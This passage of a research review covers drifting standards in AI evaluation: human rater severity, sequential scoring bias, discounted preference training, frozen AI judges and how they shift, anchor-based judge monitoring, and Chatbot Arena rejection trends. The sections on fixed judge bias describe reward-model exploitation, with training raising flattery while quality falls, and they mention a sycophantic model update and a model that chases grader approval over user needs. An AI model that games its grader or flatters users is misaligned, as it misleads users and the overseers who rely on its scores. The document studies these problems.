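*Reliability of AI Agents* applies such a model to Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruiting company micro1. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026 and completed a checklist covering nine aspects of each interview. Reviewer A worked on every batch, alone until late May. Reviewer B then took over about half of each batch.

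On the same batches, B's checklist scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. B joined as the agent was improving, so the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusted for reviewer differences, the average rose by 0.102 a month, and A's scores alone rose by 0.124.

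A single severity number would not have described how B differed from A. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on delays but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure. B was also more lenient on critical failures, reporting them less often than A. Across nine batches, the gap in their overall checklist scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied more than chance would explain but showed no trend.

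The researchers recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on all batches. Developers should estimate severity within batches, separately for each type of question, before they interpret any trend.

The adjusted trend still assumes that A's standard stayed the same. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports a real improvement. But the tickets can't show whether the agent improved exactly as much as the scores did, and if A became harsher, the agent improved more than the scores did.

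Reviewers also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10, which rose by only 0.03 standard deviations a month after adjustment, too little to distinguish from zero. A rising standard could explain the difference, because an overall impression leaves reviewers to decide what counts as good. But an overall impression can also reflect problems that the checklist misses. When one pre-release version of the agent got worse, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while most checklist scores barely moved.

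Most of the movement in the agent's score came in three jumps, not in the many small steps that the random-step model assumes. One of the jumps, in late May, matched no recorded release. Raters' standards might also jump, for example when a much better chatbot comes out, and the random-step model would spread that jump over several batches.

### Changes in accuracy

Crowdsourcing researchers face a similar problem with questions that have right answers. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) describes the standard methods, which estimate the right answers and each worker's reliability together and treat reliability as fixed. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) lets reliability change with the worker's attention, and *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) updates it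 after every task.

The evidence that workers' accuracy changes is mixed. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024), a worker's accuracy on one set of tasks sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, though small sets can produce large gaps by chance. But for two workers who each gave more than 50,000 labels, accuracy on neighboring sets was correlated above 0.3, which chance alone wouldn't explain.

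*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found much more stability in nine million image labels and descriptions collected over three to nine months. Among people who did at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed by only about 3 percentage points on average between start and finish. A worker's first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4%. When new workers checked 15,000 of the items six months later, their majority decisions matched the original ones 99.3% of the time.

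These results are reassuring about fatigue, but most of the checks tested factual judgments, such as whether a description matched an image. Workers can stay accurate about facts while changing their minds about how good an answer has to be.

Models that estimate raters' accuracy can also give misleading results when raters' standards drift together. If a model measures accuracy by agreement with the majority and most raters become harsher, the harsher ratings appear correct and a rater who keeps the old standard looks unreliable.

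### Scores that depend on what came before

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, assume that a rater's scale follows from the items the rater has already seen. In their model, apart from noise,

score = rank so far / (position + 1)

Ranks count up from the worst item seen so far. The first item always scores 1/2, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. Wang and Pananjady prove that if the items come in random order, this scoring is the most accurate way to guess an item's final place, measured by squared error.

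Suppose five outputs have true ranks of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, where 5 is the best.

| Position | True rank | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The last output is better than the first but gets a lower score, because it follows three better ones. The effect grows as a model improves. If the 2nd through 99th outputs were all better than the first, a 100th output exactly as good as the first would score only about 0.02.

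The correction rebuilds the ranking one output at a time:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. For the output in position t, find the whole number from 1 to t that, divided by t + 1, comes closest to its score.
3. Insert the output at that place in the list, counting from the worst.
4. Repeat for the next output.

In the example, the last score of 0.33 equals 2/6, so the algorithm correctly ranks the fifth output second from the bottom. The algorithm needs no anchor items because it assumes the rater's scale follows the formula. It recovers only the order of the outputs, not how much better one is than another.

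Wang and Pananjady tested the idea by showing online workers circles one at a time and asking which tenth of the whole set each belonged to by size. One group saw the same five large circles twice and gave them an average of 7.9 out of 10 the first time and 6.8 the second. Another group, which had first seen five small circles, gave the large ones an average of 9.0. In a separate test using the order in the table, 25 workers correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of them gave scores that contradicted this.

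The correction had mixed results. When workers saw five circles in every possible order, their raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm overcorrected. To allow for earlier experience, Wang and Pananjady assume that the rater has already seen some imaginary items, which makes the correction milder. In the test with repeated large circles, the algorithm beat the raw scores with 5 or 10 such items but did badly with none. The algorithm also beat the raw scores in the test that used the order in the table.

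A developer would have to estimate this number for each rater. Wang and Pananjady suggest choosing the values that make two raters of the same sequence agree most closely, but leave the details to future work. They recommend using the corrected ranking to supplement the scores rather than replace them.

The method has other limits for professional raters. The model treats someone who has read 10,000 answers as so experienced that the algorithm would hardly change their scores. The formula also gives old items the same influence as recent ones, which doesn't suit a rater who forgets the old ones. After 100 outputs, each score on a five-point scale covers about 20 places in the ranking, so the algorithm can place a new output only roughly.

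### Giving old comparisons less weight

Another approach is to let old judgments fade without estimating anyone's severity. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

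γ^(T − t − 1)

T is the present, t is when the rater made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those from ten steps earlier 0.60, and those from 50 steps earlier 0.08.

The method assumes a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time. A rise in the raters' general standard still cancels out of each comparison, so the discount deals with changes in what raters value, such as a shift from fluency to accuracy.

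If preferences haven't changed, discounting throws away useful information. With 100 equally large time steps and γ at 0.95, the weighted data are about as informative as 39 unweighted steps. Son and colleagues derive a value of γ that falls as the possible drift grows, but developers would have to estimate an upper limit on the total drift before they could use the formula.

The tests used a small language model, Llama 2 7B, and artificial drift. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that weighted all comparisons equally. Adding the time step to each prompt did not help much.

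In other tests, one reward model supplied the early preferences and another the later ones. The method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when most of the preferences reversed late in the data. Without drift, the method matched ordinary DPO.

These tests show that the method can follow a large change, but raters who gradually get used to better answers may change much less. In some tests, the researchers also set γ using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know.

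Later work has made the updating more selective or more frequent. *PEARL* (2026) is designed to discard old preferences only for users whose preferences have changed. Its tests include preferences that change quickly and then settle, but exclude endless drift as unrealistic. Raters' standards could be an exception, because they might keep shifting as long as the model improves. *PREFER* (2026), which summarizes reviews for individual users, adapted to a simulated shift in their interests after a delay, because feedback arrives only after each summary.

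Two other papers provide theoretical support. *ATLAS* (2026) shows that, in a simplified case of drifting preferences, total error grows more slowly than time if training regularly updates the reference model, the starting point it keeps the model close to. With a fixed reference, error can grow in proportion to time. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that a system that never learns from feedback on its actions will keep making mistakes after preferences switch, while one that corrects itself after the first mistake makes only about one mistake per switch. The proof assumes that the feedback correctly identifies what the user now wants.

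### Is the newest standard the right one?

Discounting old labels makes sense only if the newer ones are better. Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important, and in their tests they accordingly count a prediction as correct when it matches the final preferences.

The assumption matters even more if a developer applies the same discount to ratings or accept/reject verdicts, where a rising standard doesn't cancel out. In the earlier accept/reject example, a reward model trained equally on all five verdicts gave an output of quality 6.5 a 40% chance of approval. If each batch counts half as much as the next, the chance falls to about 10%, which better predicts what the current raters will say. But if the raters have only become harder to please, the output is as useful as before, and the discount has removed most of the evidence that people once accepted it.

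Recent labels can also be worse. If raters have become tired or started to reward length, they would have the most influence on training when their judgment was poorest.

A developer who wants to please today's users can reasonably argue that those users' current preferences are what count. Old labels are also plainly wrong if the facts have changed, or if raters have since learned to spot invented citations. The case for discounting old labels therefore depends on why raters' judgments changed, which can't be determined from the labels' dates.

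A severity model with anchor items avoids this choice. It estimates the standard in each batch, so the developer can convert all the scores to whichever batch's standard seems best and keep the old ratings at full weight. Ji and Chen also avoid the choice by turning the ten scores in each five-second window into 45 comparisons, counting differences of less than 5% of the scale as no preference. Comparing ratings only within a batch would similarly remove the shared standard without discarding old judgments, but it wouldn't correct for a change in what raters value.

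The test with known flaws, described earlier, could help a developer choose the discount. Newer labels deserve more weight if the current raters catch more of the flaws, but not if they reject more outputs without catching more flaws.

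## The case for a frozen AI judge

The methods so far rely on human raters and correct for shifts in their standards. A developer could instead use an AI judge, a language model that receives an output with written instructions and returns a score or a choice. If the judge's weights, prompt and settings never change, its standard can't shift through fatigue, exposure to better outputs or turnover among raters. The standard would stay the same as the model improved, so scores given a year apart would be comparable without correction.

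An AI judge also makes it cheap to re-score old outputs. A lab can hardly ask its raters to re-score two years of outputs, but it can run a judge over the whole archive. Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) puts the price of one call to a strong judge at about $0.0016, so re-scoring 100,000 short answers would cost about $160. A developer who switches judges can therefore put all the old outputs on the new judge's scale.

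Developers can use AI feedback at the same points in training as human labels. The judge can choose the better of two outputs, and the developer then trains a reward model on those choices. Alternatively, the judge's score can serve directly as the reward. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers use such verdicts for reward modeling, for filtering synthetic training data and in other stages of training. It also reports that slow, costly human annotation had held evaluation back for years.

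### How a frozen judge can change

When a judge runs on another company's servers, that company can replace the model without telling anyone. Li measured the effect of one replacement by having Gemini 3.5 Flash re-score about 1,500 chatbot answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored for five qualities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.02 to 0.07 for four of the qualities and barely changed for correctness. Li then kept the original model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. The average helpfulness score fell by 0.15, equivalent to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

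Small edits to a judge's prompt can also change its scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge of financial advice whose scores for unrelated answers shifted after developers added one example of a 4-point answer to its prompt. A developer can prevent silent replacements of the judge by running a downloaded model. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) recommend recording every judge's version, access date, settings and prompt.

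Even with identical weights and instructions, a judge's verdict can depend on what else is in its prompt. The prompt may include an earlier score, for example as a tag on a revised answer, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that such scores compromise the independence of the new one. Developers also put many outputs in one prompt to save money. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested the effect of batching on five small open models, which judged 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. One model graded a correct student answer as correct when the answer was alone in the prompt, partly correct in two batches, and correct in a third.

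Overall accuracy hardly changed, because some items moved up while others moved down. Many items lie close to the cutoff between two verdicts, so a small change in score can flip the verdict. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, with the cutoff at the median, a new batch flips 4.5% of decisions if the rest of the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in the judge's underlying scores, and 14.4% if it accounts for 10%.

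Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a pattern in AI judges that resembles the contrast effect in people. Three commercial models each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a different random order each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The other two judges were also less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting one.

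This could bring back a weak form of moving standard. As a model improves, more of the outputs the judge sees in the same prompt are acceptable. At Gemini's rates, the judge would accept a typical output about 70% of the time when half the verdicts before it were acceptances, and 67% of the time when nearly all were. Li and Ding did not test better sets of proposals, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. They also found that strictness varied from one batch to the next. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 25% chance in one that much stricter, even though every batch held the same 30 proposals.

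Larger models do somewhat better. In Xie and Alanwar's follow-up with models two to four times the size, putting items in new batches changed 6–15% of decisions. Voting over nine different orders of the same batch eliminated less than half of these changes. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt. The developer can avoid most of the extra cost by processing the shared instructions once and reusing the result.

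A judge that keeps learning may drift in a different direction from human raters. When members of a category become rare, people tend to stretch the category to cover ambiguous cases, so raters who see fewer bad answers might start to call borderline ones bad. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 conference paper, reports the opposite effect in a standard AI model for sequential learning. As the mix of examples changed, the model put ambiguous cases in the category that had become common. The model was still learning, so the result doesn't apply to a frozen judge, and it wasn't a language model judging answers. But the result suggests that a judge retrained on each new batch of labels could become more lenient as good outputs become common.

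### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Companies also use AI judges to monitor finished products. When the average score falls, either the product has gotten worse or the judge has become harsher. Li's method separates the two by giving the judge its own anchor items:

1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside some outputs with human scores that will never change. Li used 200.
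2. At every fifth new output, the current judge also re-scores one randomly chosen anchor.
3. A running test compares the gap between the judge's score and the human score with the average gap at the start.
4. A second test watches for a fall in the scores of new outputs.
5. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or soon enough after the other test, the developer concludes that the judge changed. If only the second test raises an alarm, or the anchor test follows much later, the developer concludes that the product got worse.

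The anchors and their human scores stay the same even when the product changes, so only a change in the judge can systematically move the gap between its scores and the human ones.

The running test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ(g_0 − g)

Here g is the gap between the two scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and g_0 is its average at the start. λ is the size of the bet, which must be set before the new score is known. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals g_0 on average, so the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten of these bets at once, two for each of the five qualities, with one to detect a harsher judge and the other a more lenient one. The risk of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

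Suppose the judge becomes harsher by 0.15, which lowers the rescaled gap by 0.075. With λ at 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.075, so the stake passes 100 after 64 anchors, or about 320 new outputs. Real scores are noisier and Li's bets vary in size, but the median delay with the stricter prompt was similar, at 370 outputs.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 scored items, with the change introduced after the first 300. The table shows how often the method correctly identified the judge as the cause.

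| Change to the judge | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

When the judge model changed, the method never attributed the shift in scores to the product. This case was easier, though, because the new model was more lenient and the test on new outputs reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt lowered scores, and the method still usually identified the cause. In half of those runs the product had also gotten worse, which the method doesn't report separately, so the developer has to fix the judge first and then check the product again.

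The anchor test raised a false alarm in 3% of runs where nothing had changed. Li compares it with what he calls the industry default, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores each time a new score arrives. That test raised false alarms in 75% of runs on chatbot answers and 67% on summaries, because each repetition carries a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Good results required frequent checks. The test detected the change of model in just 4 of 60 runs on either dataset when it used only 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs. The full setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. It detected the change after a median of about 500 outputs, during which a training run could collect many inconsistent rewards. The test also pools anchors from all topics, so it might miss a change that affects only how the judge scores code.

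### A fixed bias under training

A frozen judge also keeps its original mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with about half for random choices.

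The pairs deliberately exaggerate features that models tend to overvalue, so 39.4% isn't an estimate of how often judges go wrong on ordinary answers. Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% of those testing lists, which people also liked. The AI judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

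Some of this probably comes from people. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A model can learn this tendency as a rule and apply it where people wouldn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models extra training on examples in which the exaggerated answer loses, but conflicts fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

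A constant bias does less harm in a single measurement than in training. Suppose the judge's score is

q + bx − r

where x is the amount of flattery in an answer and b is the bonus the judge gives for each unit of it. If two versions of a model flatter equally, they get the same bonus, and the difference between their scores is still correct. Training, however, looks for anything that raises the score, and x is often easier to raise than q.

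For example, if each flattering sentence earns a bonus of 0.3 but lowers the answer's real quality by 0.1, the judge's score rises by 0.2 per sentence. With r at 0, an answer of quality 6 that gains ten such sentences falls to quality 5, while its score rises to 8. Under the penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model, optimal training with λ at 0.1 would multiply the odds of each extra sentence by about 7, and the judge's scores would rise steadily throughout.

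Raters who have read hundreds of flattering answers may eventually stop giving credit for flattery, which would remove the incentive for it. In that case, the raters' shifting standard would protect the model from a mistake that a frozen judge would keep rewarding. This protection isn't reliable, since the ChatGPT update that turned out too sycophantic had learned partly from users' votes.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wants. This is one person's impression of a finished model and doesn't show how the model came to behave that way.

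### When the model outgrows its judge

A frozen judge may be more capable than the model at the start of training and less capable by the end. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges trained on answers from older, weaker models. Each judge had to pick which of two answers to a math problem was correct. In all nine combinations of judge and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on answers from newer, stronger models.

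Retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so unfamiliar answers must have caused some of the errors. But retraining also changes the standard a judge applies, so the developer has to choose between a fixed standard and one that keeps up with the model, or re-score the old outputs after every update.

A weaker judge can even rank models backward. Suppose a judge is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong about the other 20. Model A answers 85 correctly, those 80 and 5 more, while model B answers 95 correctly, the same 80 and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. It therefore agrees with A on 95 questions and with B on only 85, and ranks A first. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that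 this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every model gets right everything that the judge does.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still make such errors. One that gives the correct verdict 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further information, its ranking would be reliable only for models more than 30 points apart, and the leading models often differ by a few points at most.

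Developers can correct a judge with a small sample of human labels. They take the judge's average score on many outputs and add the average difference between human and judge scores on the sample. Dorner and colleagues calculate how many human labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, the sample becomes at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as informative. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. The factor is then at most 2, so 1,000 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth no more than 2,000 human labels alone. In tests on a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot answers, the savings nearly always stayed below this limit, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

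The proof covers measuring a model's average score, not training on the judge's verdicts. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so the limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier, as it can be for code that comes with tests. But a developer who uses an outdated judge to track progress on open-ended questions will still need at least half as many human labels as before.

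Research is one kind of work that isn't easy to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the models, including some of the best at other kinds of work, scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Still, a model can become very capable without becoming a reliable judge of this kind of work.

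### Checking the judge against people

An AI judge's measured accuracy on TASTE can also depend on whether it has to match ratings people gave before or after discussion. The researchers first rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. It was 68% among the revised ratings that researchers were highly confident in, and reached 77% once the benchmark kept only proposal pairs with a large difference in scores.

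Developers usually validate a judge by checking how closely its scores match a reference. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this covers only one aspect of validity. When the reference is human ratings, the raters' standards may also have shifted. In the earlier accept/reject example, a judge frozen at the original standard would match the first raters perfectly. By the fifth version, it would accept nearly every output while the raters accepted 79%, so its agreement with them would fall to about 79% without any change in the judge.

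Checking the judge against Li's anchors would correctly show that it was stable, because the anchors carry human scores from the start. Li acknowledges that these scores can become outdated and recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically. But if the developer then adjusts the judge to match the new labels, its standard stays fixed between adjustments and rises with the raters' at each one. If the developer keeps the old labels, the judge continues to overlook whatever the first raters did, such as invented citations.

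More human ratings can show that people's ratings now differ from the judge's, but not which are right. To find that out, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's standard, such as whether the code runs or the cited papers exist.

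## Do raters grow harsher, or does something else change?

Correcting for rising standards makes sense only if raters' standards actually rise. In the largest public test of this, Chen and colleagues studied whether people on Chatbot Arena came to reject more answers from models that had not changed.

Arena's visitors write their own prompts and learn the models' names only after they vote. The researchers used votes from May 1, 2023 to August 14, 2024. This period began just after the site added the "both are bad" button. They excluded 23 models whose names could refer to changing versions, which left 33 dated releases, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with fixed, published weights. Pairs of these frozen models received 1,260,967 votes.

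Arena kept adding strong models and retiring weak ones, so the overall rejection rate can't show whether voters became harsher. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted

chance of "both are bad" = α_p + β × months since May 2023

Here α_p is a separate baseline, or fixed effect, for each pair of models p. It accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair changed. Suppose voters reject both answers from a strong pair 10% of the time in January and 14% in March, and both answers from a weak pair 30% and then 34% of the time. Then β is 2 percentage points a month, even if the site shows the strong pair much more often in March.

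### What changed in the votes

Rejections of the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Ties hardly changed, so the extra rejections replaced votes for one of the answers. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. Rejections rose for all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

The rise in rejections is clearer than its speed. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and about half the votes went to pairs that were on the site together for roughly two months or less, so the estimate of 1.71 comes mostly from many short, overlapping periods. In month-by-month estimates, rejections of the same pairs were 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. For the few pairs that people judged for more than six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month.

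Some of the rise was also sudden. Rejections jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on August 7, when daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. Voters' standards are unlikely to have risen that much overnight, so the August jump probably reflects different visitors, different prompts or a change to the site. Excluding the final week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

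If only the standard for acceptance had risen, choices between two answers should have stayed about the same, and in 2024 they did. Among votes for one of the answers, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Its total change over the period was probably no more than 1.9 points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

The first months look different. The stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Rejections had risen by 6.5 points by December, but that would explain only about 4 points of the fall even if all of those votes would otherwise have gone to the stronger model. The rest may be chance, since there were few votes and they covered a small set of early models. But voters may also have changed how they compared answers, so the evidence for stable comparisons comes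 mainly from 2024.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to test other explanations. The table shows some of the results, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in rejections (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | ±0.35 |
| Adjusted for features of the prompt and conversation | 1.57 | ±0.29 |
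| Easy English prompts only | 1.30 | ±0.33 |
| Within periods when the voting page didn't change | 1.03 | ±0.61 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | ±0.39 |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 | ±0.57 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | ±0.31 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | ±0.25 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | ±1.33 |
| Voters' first votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 | ±0.25 |

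### Harder prompts

An old model looks worse if people start asking it harder questions. Chen and colleagues did not have the text of the prompts or answers, but they knew each prompt's language and length, whether it involved code or math, and which of seven difficulty tags applied. A language model assigned the tags, using the same criteria throughout. Adjusting for these features reduced the trend only slightly, and rejections also rose in each of the seven most common languages.

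But the tags are coarse, and two prompts with the same tags can differ greatly in difficulty. The measured features together explain only 2% of the variation in rejections within pairs. If unmeasured features affected the trend in the same way, prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation before the trend disappeared.

Chen and colleagues note that this is about twelve times what the measured features explain, but it is still possible. It would hold if voters rejected both answers to 53% of the hardest fifth of prompts and to 8% of the rest, which averages out to the observed 17%. But in this example, the share of hard prompts would have to grow by nearly 4 percentage points every month to produce the whole rise, and the difficulty tags should have captured much of a change that large.

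The best test would compare verdicts on identical prompts. Among prompts the site flagged as recurring often, the trend was 1.61 points a month, plus or minus 1.9, so it could be zero.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 that the site's operator has since released, including their text and any "both are bad" votes. Researchers could use them to compare verdicts on similar prompts. But the data cover only about three months, and a redesign in May changed what voters see. After voting, people can now continue the conversation with two new models, which receive the winning answer as context. LMArena also reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding. Part of the increase in hard prompts may come from a new classifier, which recognized more of them in tests than the old one did.

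### Changes to the site

A new layout or button could make people more willing to reject both answers. Arena's public code shows 56 changes to the voting page during the study, eleven of them large. Chen and colleagues estimated the trend separately within the periods between changes, so that a jump at a change would not count toward it. Rejections still rose by 1.03 points a month. The jumps at the large changes averaged 1.6 points in either direction, the same as at arbitrary dates chosen for comparison. The code history records when programmers changed the page, which may not be exactly when visitors saw the new version.

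### Changes to the models

Many models change while keeping the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from composite ones. Its accuracy fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

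*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a later test by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. OpenAI also kept the name GPT-4o through the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, which it withdrew within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

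The Arena study excluded model names that companies openly reuse for new versions, but dated releases can change too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares the same fixed version of a model in June and August. At a low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of the configuration codes that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, covering six model names over two months. None of the names, even those with dates, consistently referred to one configuration. But the code can change when only the supporting software has changed, so this doesn't show that the answers changed.

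Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in model outputs. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities of possible first words or word fragments in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. The method can detect differences too small for a user to notice, so a suspected change doesn't mean a model got worse.

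These findings make the Arena results for models with published weights less secure. Rejections also rose faster for those models than for the dated OpenAI and Anthropic models. Chen and colleagues had no record of the models' settings, so they checked whether answer lengths stayed stable, and only 8 of 40 models passed. Answers from Llama 3 70B, for example, grew about 6% longer each month although its weights were fixed, so either its settings or the prompts must have changed. Rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month among the models that passed, but answers can get worse without changing length.

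Still, changes to individual models are unlikely to explain most of the trend. Models from many companies would have had to get worse at the same time, and the two models in each pair would have had to do so at similar rates. Otherwise, the stronger model's share of wins would have changed in 2024. Arena could have caused such a decline by changing every model's settings. But some models' answers became longer while others' became shorter, which doesn't suggest a new length limit.

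The trend was also largely shared across models. Rejections rose significantly on the pairs of 17 of the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. The correction described earlier, which subtracts the change on other models' pairs, removed most of the average rise, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

This correction removes any change that affects all pairs equally, so a developer can use it without knowing what caused the drift. But it isn't evidence that voters' standards caused the drift, because it would also remove the effect of harder prompts or a new page design.

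### Changes in who votes

The rise in rejections does not seem to come only from a changing pool of voters. Chen and colleagues tested this by following 24,508 voters for at least a month each, and found that rejections by the same voter rose by 1.90 points a month. Among 1,292 voters who judged the same pair more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month.

But a "voter" in these data is a network address, which a family, an office or a university can share. If different people vote from the same address in different months, they can look like one person becoming stricter. Shared addresses may especially affect the same-pair test, because an address needs many votes to see the same two models again. Leaving out the most active 1% of addresses lowers the broader same-voter trend only from 1.90 to 1.83, so the busiest shared networks don't explain that trend.

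The same person might also ask harder questions after learning what the models can do. Adjusting for the measured prompt features lowers the result for the same voter and pair only from 2.30 to 2.24, but these are the same coarse features as before.

Practice on the site seems to explain only a small part of the change. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes lowers the same-voter trend from 1.90 to 1.50. Newcomers also became harsher. First-time voters in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair than first-time voters in May 2023. They had no earlier votes on record, so they probably brought higher standards with them. They may also have been a different kind of user, which network addresses can't show.

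### Higher standards or closer reading

Arena's votes can't separate higher standards from closer reading, but an earlier experiment offers a clue.

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students spend three to five minutes fact-checking each pair of Arena answers. The students preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 87–89% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary voters, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo 83–89% of the time, compared with 76%. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters often overlooked factual errors.

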